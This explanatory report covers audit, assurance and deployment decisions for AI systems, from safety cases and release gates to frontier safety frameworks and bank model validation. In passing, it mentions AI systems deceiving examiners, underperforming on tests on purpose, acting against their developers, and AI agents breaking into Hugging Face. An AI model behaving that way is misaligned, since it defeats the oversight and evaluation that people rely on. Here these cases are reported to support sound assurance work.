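# Audit and assurance capacity for AI systems and the decision to deploy

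## What do audit and assurance of an AI system mean?

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, using evidence the auditor has examined. Assurance is the reasoned statement that an audit can produce, which lets others rely on a claim about the system without repeating the work. Both words come mainly from accounting, where investors and lenders depend on figures they cannot check themselves.

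People who depend on an AI system often cannot judge it for themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model did not train it and usually cannot look inside it, and the hospital's patients know even less. Publishing more information helps only up to a point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits for the companies that build the most capable models, argues that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading the confidential records themselves and publishing only a conclusion.

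### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort incoming referral letters by urgency. An evaluation measures what the system can do or how it behaves. For example, staff could run it on 2,000 old letters and count the urgent ones it missed. If it missed six, the evaluation would not establish whether six is too many.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are fulfilled. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit begins, because a hospital that chooses its threshold after seeing an AI system's score can always choose one that the system passes. An audit also differs from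 an impact assessment, in which an organisation draws up an open-ended list of possible harms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes the two by their outcome, since an external audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on.

Verification and validation are narrower terms that are often used. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The claim that a system got a certain test score can be verified, but the claim that it will work in particular clinics can only be validated. Most claims about deployment are of the second kind.

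Assurance sits on top of all this testing and checking. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, describes it as a separate layer, in which an independent practitioner applies professional judgement to the test evidence and issues an opinion that others can reasonably rely on. (Shea Brown's company, BABL AI, works in AI auditing and trains auditors, so Brown has a commercial interest in the argument.)

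Certification is more formal. The standard definition, from the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021), is a "third-party attestation" about a product, process, system or person. The Forum was a global association in this field until 2026. To attest is to issue a statement, after a decision, that someone has shown that the requirements are met. A supplier's attestation about its own product is only a declaration. Even a certificate carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, according to the ISO/IEC wording reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifying body is competent.

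### Where AI auditing came from

AI audit and assurance took their vocabulary from fields that used it differently. Financial audit contributed the independent opinion on another party's statement, given under professional rules. Engineers in safety-critical industries contributed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Journalists and academics have also tested AI systems. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial face-analysis software in 2018. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call the COMPAS investigation an audit, as many researchers do. By the stricter standard in *A Framework for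 Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, outsiders who test a product without access to the system behind it are not auditing in the conventional sense. The journalists mostly called their work analysis or investigation.

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues described how developers can audit their own systems. A team inside the company examines a system before release and produces documents along the way, such as risk analyses and test reports. This team can catch faults while they are still easy to fix. But Verma and colleagues report that the public and other external parties do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. New York City instead passed a law in 2021 that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools.

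### Who does the review

Auditors classify reviews by the reviewer's relationship to the organisation or product under review. In a first-party review, an organisation examines itself or its own product. In a second-party review, the reviewer has an interest as a user, as when a bank inspects a supplier's model before buying it. In a third-party review, the reviewer is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

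The labels depend on control and interest, not on whether the reviewer is a separate company. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a hired consultant who acts for an organisation and under its control is doing first-party work. This matters for AI because much "external testing" happens on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. An outside laboratory that tests what the developer chooses, and publishes only what the developer allows, is closer to a first-party reviewer than it may appear.

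Official usage is also inconsistent. The 2020 vocabulary lists consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The phrase "third-party audit" is therefore less informative than knowing who chose the examiner, who set the scope and who could have stopped the report.

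### The parts of an assurance engagement

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the accounting profession's current international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. In plain terms, an engagement under it has six parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence, an examiner, an opinion and a reader who relies on the opinion.

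The claim is the result of measuring something against the criterion. Usually the organisation or its contractor does the measuring and the examiner checks the result, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the examiner does the measuring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* applies both types to AI and argues that direct engagements guard better against rubber-stamping, while checking the organisation's own tests costs less at scale if it has a competent internal team.

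Most of the difficulty lies in the criterion. The IAASB asks for five properties:

- Relevance: the resulting information helps the readers make their decision.
- Completeness: it omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect that decision.
- Reliability: different examiners who apply the criterion in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias.
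- Understandability: the readers can follow it.

Requirements can easily be incomplete. If the hospital requires only that the system flag 98 percent of urgent letters, a system that flags every letter will pass even though it is useless. The hospital also needs to set a limit on false alarms.

Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The IAASB expects it to be generally persuasive rather than conclusive, and less objective when the claim is about the future. Unlike financial statements, which stay the same between readings, a model's outputs can vary between runs and between groups of users. Brown lists unsettled questions, including how many outputs make a sufficient sample and what counts as a material error in a system that is probabilistic by design.

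The examiner must be independent, sceptical, and competent in both assurance and the subject. IAASB rules forbid the examiner to accept a job as an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable, or if the client limits the work so tightly that the examiner could not reach a conclusion, unless the law requires the engagement. An examiner who goes ahead can give a clean opinion, a qualified one ("except for" a stated matter), an adverse one, or a disclaimer, which means that the evidence did not allow a conclusion.

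Assurance, by definition, also involves an audience, because its purpose is to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject matter. A developer may learn a great deal by testing its model thoroughly, but the testing does not provide assurance if the developer tells nobody about it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Professional auditors offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, which differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. Engagement risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts more risk but must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

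The wording of the opinion shows which level applies. In a reasonable assurance opinion, the examiner states that the system met the hospital's requirement in all material respects. In a limited assurance opinion, the examiner states only that, on the work done, nothing came to their attention to suggest that the system had failed the requirement. The second opinion is weaker, because an examiner who looked at very little would also have noticed nothing wrong, but hurried readers may take the two to mean the same thing.

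For limited assurance, the practitioner may rely on interviews with staff and on checks that the figures look plausible, and may sample fewer items. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must also examine the organisation's internal controls, and must do more than ask the people in charge. In the hospital, limited assurance might mean interviewing the test team and reading its report. Reasonable assurance might mean drawing a fresh sample of letters, running the system again and checking how doctors had decided which letters were urgent.

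Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, which is why the IAASB requires each to include a summary of the procedures. A practitioner may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance because the evidence for the higher level could not be found. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because the practitioner samples, relies on imperfect controls and uses judgement.

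Brown argues that the professional framework already settles independence, evidence and reporting for AI audits, and that the main shortage is of suitable criteria for how AI systems behave. The European Commission's choice of the standard as a benchmark for audits of very large online platforms supports the first claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels instead of two, with reasonable assurance corresponding to only the second. They want the extra levels because developers might deceive examiners. Under the accounting standard, an examiner may normally accept documents as genuine unless there is cause for doubt, whereas the top of their scale is for readers who think a developer might cheat. The two positions are compatible for most purposes. A hospital buying a sorting tool mainly needs protection from error and wishful thinking, which the existing levels were built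 to provide, but a government that wants to know whether a company is hiding a training run needs a kind of assurance that accountants do not ordinarily supply.

The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) contains no project on AI assurance, only information-gathering on other specialised engagements, so accountants who provide assurance on AI systems will be working from the general standard for some time.

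### Two statements about one system

An examiner cannot assess the claim "We are committed to safe deployment" because it doesn't specify a system, a use, or a threshold for "safe". The commitment is also a state of mind, so it is hard to think of a test result that would show the claim to be false. For this reason, the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Brundage and colleagues cite a similar claim, "we thought about safety before deploying this system", as one so trivial that verifying it has little value.

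The invented hospital could instead publish this:

> On 3 March the medical director approved version 4.2 for sorting adult cardiology referrals at our two clinics. In January we had required it to flag at least 98 percent of urgent letters and no more than 30 percent of the rest. On 2,000 past letters it flagged 394 of the 400 urgent ones and 416 of the other 1,600. A nurse still reads every letter within two working days. The approval lapses if the supplier changes the model, or if a monthly check finds that it missed more than 2 percent of urgent letters.

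| Part | What the statement gives | What an examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adult cardiology referrals, two clinics, version 4.2 | Look for the system running elsewhere, or in another version |
| Criterion | 98 percent of urgent letters, at most 30 percent of the rest | Confirm that the January record predates the test |
| Evidence | Counts from 2,000 past letters | Rerun the test and recheck the urgency labels |
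| Person who decided | The medical director, on 3 March | Read the approval and ask what the director had seen |
| Conditions | Nurse review, monthly check, no change of model | Inspect the logs for late reviews and skipped checks |

It is worth having because any line of it could turn out to be false. Its evidence can also be criticized. The system flagged 98.5 percent of the urgent letters, which meets the requirement, but 400 letters is a small sample. A system with a true miss rate of 2.5 percent, which fails the requirement, would still miss six or fewer urgent letters out of 400 in about one test in eight. A careful examiner would raise this, and the hospital might respond with a larger test or point out that a nurse reads every letter anyway.

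A clean opinion would not show that 98 percent was the right threshold, and patients might have chosen a different one. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the intended users helped select the criteria. Vague commitments can also be useful if the organisation turns them into a written policy with thresholds that an auditor can check its conduct against.

An organisation's assurance capacity is what it needs to make a statement of the second kind and have it checked: people with the skill to test the system and judge the results, standards to test against, access to the system and its records, and authority over the decision to deploy, so that a bad result can keep the system out of use.

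## What turns test results into a decision to deploy?

An organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to define its use, set a limit on tolerable harm, test the system, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and argue that this risk is acceptable. It then has to decide and record the conditions under which the decision holds. Most of the judgement comes before and after testing. For example, a hypothetical retailer might want an AI service assistant to issue refunds without a human agent.

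### Defining the use and the tolerable harm

The retailer first writes down what the assistant may do. It may refund up to €200 on recent orders, by text chat, in about 50,000 cases a month. Everything else goes to a human agent. The testers draw their cases from within these limits, and their results apply only there. If the company later adds telephone calls or larger sums, it needs new evidence.

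Next, the retailer defines a serious error as a refund of more than €50 that the customer was not owed, and decides that it can tolerate an average of five a month. The managers who answer for the losses have to set this limit, because it depends on what an error costs and what the service is worth, which test results can't establish. They set it before anyone runs a test.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

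The testers draw 3,000 past cases at random, run the assistant on each and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may well not appear in 3,000 cases. The retailer therefore needs an upper bound on the rate.

Call the chance of a serious error in any one case *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper bound is then the value of *p* at which

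(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the serious error rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At 50,000 cases a month, that could mean 50 serious errors, ten times what the retailer can tolerate. The actual number may be close to zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show it.

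Five errors in 50,000 cases is a rate of 0.01 percent. To lower the bound to that rate, the retailer needs 3/0.0001 = 30,000 clean tests. Alternatively, it can launch now and cap the assistant at 5,000 cases a month, since 0.1 percent of 5,000 is also five. If staff check every live case and find no serious error, the retailer will reach 30,000 clean cases in about five and a half months.

Requiring a perfect score can fail good systems. An assistant that would make one serious error every two months, a tenth of the limit, has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one in 30,000 tests. One error raises the bound to about eight errors a month, so the assistant fails. A retailer that wants to allow for one error should plan about 47,500 tests from the start, because testers who add tests after a bad result until the numbers look better will get a bound that is too low.

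### When the tests differ from real use

The derivation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same population as the live cases. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test score supports statistical predictions only about other tasks from the same set, and that real tasks do not come from a standard set.

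Small differences in how the tests are written and marked change the bound a lot. Suppose the testers had written 300 cases and reworded each one ten ways. If the assistant treats all ten wordings alike, they have in effect run only 300 tests, and the bound is 1 percent, or 500 errors a month. If the people marking the results miss half of the serious errors, the original bound doubles to 100 a month.

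Dishonest customers are a bigger problem. The past cases include nobody who has learned to trick an AI assistant, because the retailer did not have one. Suppose that 2 percent of live cases, or 1,000 a month, are attempts to trick the assistant, and that one in twenty works. The assistant would then make 50 serious errors a month even after a flawless test, and testing it on another 27,000 past cases would not reveal the problem. The retailer has to hire people to attack the assistant. They can find out which tricks work but not how often customers will use them, so the rule of three does not apply to their results.

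### Residual risk and the safety case

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The retailer could add a second check on each refund before paying it. If the check stops nine out of ten serious errors, the upper bound on those that get through falls from 50 a month to five, without further tests of the assistant. But the nine-in-ten rate also needs evidence, and it has to hold for the errors this assistant makes. A clerk who checks a refund by reading the assistant's explanation may make the same mistake.

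*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares safety cases for AI with those in safety-critical industries. According to the paper, developers in those industries document every action they took to reduce a residual risk, and a "risk owner" then either accepts what is left or spends more on reducing it. Safeguards can also create new risks. In the paper's example, training a model on human ratings to make it refuse harmful requests also makes it more inclined to flatter its users. The risk owner has to accept or address that risk too.

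A safety case puts all this into one argument that a reviewer can attack link by link. The retailer's main claim would be that the assistant, in the defined use, will cause no more than five serious errors a month on average. It holds only if each of these is true:

- The test cases resemble the live ones, apart from deliberate fraud.
- The markers recognise a serious error when they see one.
- The second check stops at least nine errors in ten.
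- Fraudsters cannot find a trick that works often enough to break the limit.

Writing out the case makes it obvious that the last claim is the weakest. The retailer might respond by allowing only one automatic refund per customer each month.

Developers of frontier models rely on three main kinds of argument to justify deployment: that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the capability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company usually starts by testing whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the company applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum also lists flaws that reviewers find in the reasoning, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or assuming that attackers will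 not try simple techniques. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), guidance on how to use the results of risk analysis in a safety case is still underdeveloped, so two companies with similar evidence may write cases of very different strength.

### The release gate

A release gate is a point that a system may not pass until named people accept stated evidence. At the retailer, the head of customer service wants the assistant and proposes the launch. The finance director, who answers for the losses, signs the decision. The head of fraud prevention can refuse, and only the chief executive can overrule a refusal, which must be done in writing. The possible decisions are to approve the launch, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence, or reject it.

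Suppose they approve it with the cap of 5,000 cases. The record lists the version, the use, the evidence, the tolerance and any dissent. It also includes a stop rule that returns all refunds to human agents if staff find ten serious errors in a month. An assistant that averages five serious errors a month, exactly the limit, would trigger this rule by chance about one month in thirty, while one that averages ten would trigger it more than half the time.

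At frontier companies, the chief executive tends to decide whether to deploy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

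OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework bars deployment when residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless the company adds safeguards that reduce the risk to those levels. OpenAI also commits to documenting why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations.

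Such companies need more than one approval step, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release to customers.

A signature means little if the signer has not understood the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers seven questions for the signer of a safety case for a coding agent. One is which claims the signer could remove without changing the decision. Another is what they might have misjudged if the decision proved unsafe six months later. A third is what they would do if they learned that the technical team, whose judgement they had relied on, did not understand one of the risks either. A finance director who cannot explain why telephone refunds would need new tests should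 not approve the refund assistant. Someone could answer all seven questions well and still decide badly, but the questions would reveal if a signer had read only the summary.

### What frontier safety frameworks commit companies to

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

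| Area | Median | Highest company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so much of what the typical company lacks is already in writing at one or more of its competitors.

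The gaps are at the same steps the retailer had to work through. None of the twelve states a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework doesn't give an acceptable probability for such harm. This is like defining a serious refund error without deciding how many are tolerable. OpenAI's newer governance framework uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It describes estimating both severity and probability, but it also omits an acceptable probability.

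None of the companies sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The best four frameworks scored 50 percent on halting work when safeguards fall short. One of them was xAI's, which says only that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

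The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The researchers also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether its level was sensible. They describe their criteria as aspirational and concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Even allowing for these limits, the frameworks are a poor means of holding companies to account, because outsiders can't check whether a company kept its commitments unless those commitments are specific.

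### The 2026 revisions

Both leading companies have since changed their policies. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, or a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 went further. The earlier policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks at acceptable levels. The new one drops this because, Anthropic argues, a company that pauses alone lets less careful competitors take the lead. At several thresholds, the policy now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic commits to providing one itself if it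 has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In exchange, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the remaining risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current in December 2026. The retailer's equivalent would be to replace the limit of five errors a month with a promise to publish its best estimate of the errors and its reasons for continuing.

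In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports. On balance, they came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old commitment had an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. Their view of Anthropic's candour is reasonable, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with a fixed limit, but a company can defend a judgement that benefits outweigh risks at almost any level of risk.

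Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards to a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, the designation leads to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI can still release the model.

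### Must developers show safety, or must evaluators show danger?

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it is for the refund assistant after 3,000 clean tests, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the retailer must show that the assistant is safe, it cannot fully deploy it, because the tests cannot rule out as many as 50 errors a month. The assistant goes live if objectors must show that it is dangerous, because nobody has found an error.

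The second rule would often allow the deployment of an assistant that exceeds the error limit. Suppose the assistant would make 25 serious errors a month, five times the limit. An evaluator with 3,000 tests would need to find at least two errors to show at the 95 percent level that the assistant exceeds the limit, and would fail to do so about 56 percent of the time. A small testing budget therefore favours whichever side does not carry the burden of proof.

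Critics of AI evaluations argue that companies build and release models by default, and that outside evaluators, often with limited time and access, have to find something alarming enough to stop them. Because many experts consider the technology capable of catastrophe, these critics want developers to have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug manufacturers must do before selling a medicine.

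Barnett and Thiergart make the main technical argument for this position, which is that tests set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. A model may fail a task only because the evaluator asked in the wrong way. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and prompts, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A safety case that rests on "the model cannot do this" may therefore fail without any change to the model. This problem is worse than the one the rule of three deals with, because running the first test ten times as often would only have measured the 5 percent rate more precisely.

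One reply is that assessing misuse risk requires knowing what attackers could get a model to do, not the true upper limit of its abilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that evaluators currently outperform well-resourced states, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the model. They also think the reply fails for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or deliberately do badly in tests.

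Another reply is to build in a margin. OpenAI's governance framework treats one-time capability tests as a lower bound, and the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That moves part of the burden of proof onto the developer. But in the same document, OpenAI relies on some evaluations to help show that a model has not reached a threshold, which is the inference Barnett and Thiergart reject. The protection also depends on the size of the margin, which OpenAI does not publish.

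Whether a developer must make an affirmative case for safety can depend on a single classification. Anthropic's earlier policy required such a case once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Williams and Freund note that a company facing expensive obligations above a threshold has a reason to conclude that it is still below. Requiring the affirmative case for every new frontier model would remove that incentive.

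Barnett and Thiergart see no method, even in theory, for measuring what an advanced model is inclined to do in new situations. If they are right, a developer could not meet a full burden of proof that such a model is safe, and a rule requiring that proof would amount to a ban. Some critics would welcome a ban. Others reply that where no law requires proof of safety, the public has to persuade legislators to demand it, and that evaluators are building the tests such a law would need.

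The strict rule is easier to defend when every developer has to follow it, since Anthropic objects to pausing because its competitors would not pause. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

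## Who does the work, and how many people does it take?

Whoever has the burden of proof, an organisation needs people to test its AI systems, people to question the tests, and people to check that the questioning happened. Many large organisations divide these jobs according to the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a global professional association.

### The three lines model

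The teams that build or run a system form the first line and are responsible for its risks. At the retailer with the refund assistant, the customer service department and its engineers test the assistant and fix its faults. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They set rules and challenge the tests. The head of fraud prevention, for example, would point out that the past cases include no dishonest customers. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two groups did their work, for instance whether the finance director saw the fraud team's objections before signing, and they report to the board. They normally don't test the assistant or approve its launch.

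Companies separate the roles because the people in them have different incentives. A product manager gains from a launch and may too easily accept evidence that supports it. Risk staff have no product to launch, but they usually answer to a chief executive who may want the launch. Internal auditors answer to the board, so they can criticise the chief executive's decisions too.

The three lines are easy to confuse with first-, second- and third-party review. All three belong to the organisation, so everything they do, including internal audit, is first-party review. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in AI assurance and related work. One suggested that a company should first audit the components of a system itself and then have outsiders check its compliance with rules or standards. The paper compares this to a "four lines of defence" model in financial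 services.

### Internal audit at a frontier developer

Stelling and colleagues found a gap on internal audit in written safety frameworks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap in practice. Developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but there is little evidence that anyone checks the governance of the whole company or its compliance with its own safety framework. The paper works through the choices a developer would face in setting up an internal audit function.

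The developer has to decide on the scope first. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of refusals and filters | Fast | High | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium | How often attacks on the model succeed |
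| Governance | Who decides, what they know, who can stop a release | Slowly | Low | Whether technical controls work |

A company in a hurry will be tempted to stop after auditing governance, since auditors can do most of that work with interviews and documents. Equifax, a US credit bureau, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An audit of its governance alone could have missed those flaws.

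The developer must also choose who does the auditing. Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may question their independence. Those with the right technical skills may come from the safety team, in which case they need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the developer has to send it sensitive material. The firm may also want to sell the developer other services, a conflict of interest that auditors of every kind face. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an employee, the chief audit executive, runs the function and brings in specialists. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixed model, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

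How often to audit is harder to settle. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the organisation's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas annually and low-risk ones every two to three years. This is slow for an industry that releases a major model about every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals who used its model for cyberattacks were still directing the operations themselves. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. An audit plan written that August would have had an outdated view of the threat within three months.

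Auditing everything quarterly would be impractical, because each audit takes weeks and uses the time of the safety engineers whose work is being checked. Auditors can instead rapidly review a single problem in six to eight weeks, though this supports only limited assurance. They can also automate some checks, such as whether the company's systems record every use of an unreleased model, but then someone has to audit the checking software. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits of governance, more frequent audits where risks change quickly, and automation for system controls.

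In principle, internal auditors may see any record and question any employee. At a frontier developer, unrestricted access is a risk, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) adds a way someone might steal them. Board minutes and organisation charts are much less sensitive, and auditors need them to plan their work. Interviews and incident records are moderately sensitive, but without them auditors can establish only how a control is meant to work. Audits at Boeing, maker of the 737 MAX, found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. If a developer withholds technical evidence that an audit needs, its auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

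The board approves the audit plan and receives the results. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. They can do this without a conventional internal audit department. Reporting to the board protects auditors only if the board is willing to overrule management, and Gomez and colleagues note earlier concerns about independence at companies still led by their founders.

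### How banks check their models

Banks offer a more mature example. They have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to spot money laundering, and US regulators issued joint guidance on the risks in 2011. The regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other banking agencies.

The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They must understand the mathematics, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation that developers don't ignore them.

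Model validation is the main form this challenge takes. For a model that predicts loan defaults, it has three components:

- Conceptual soundness: validators ask whether the design, data and assumptions make sense, for example whether loans from a boom can predict defaults in a recession.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare predicted defaults with actual ones.
- Ongoing monitoring: they watch for changes in customers, products or markets that could make the model worse.

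Validation generally comes before first use. If the business need is urgent, a bank may begin use before validation, with limits or closer monitoring, much as the retailer did with its cap of 5,000 refunds. Internal auditors evaluate whether the validation is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies, but they do not repeat the validation. Bank validators therefore correspond roughly to the second line and internal auditors to the third.

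The bank adjusts its effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. The bank may do no more than list an immaterial model and watch for signs that the model has become important.

The current guidance is weaker than this description suggests. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models but leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their general risk practices to work out suitable controls for those systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the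 Currency, which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer types.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the exclusion as a sign that even the most mature discipline of risk management does not yet cover the newest systems. Chatbots are also harder to validate in practice than credit models. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so validators can score a credit model against the outcome, but when a chatbot explains a mortgage to a customer, the bank may never learn whether it misled the customer. The staffing model transfers more easily, because any organisation can appoint reviewers with expertise, independence and standing.

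### A worked headcount

Suppose a bank introduces 40 new AI systems a year and makes 150 material changes to existing ones, such as a new version of the underlying model or a new group of customers. Its second-line reviewers spend 120 hours on each new system and 40 on each change. Each reviewer works 45 weeks a year and has 30 hours a week for reviews after meetings, training and administration, or 1,350 hours a year.

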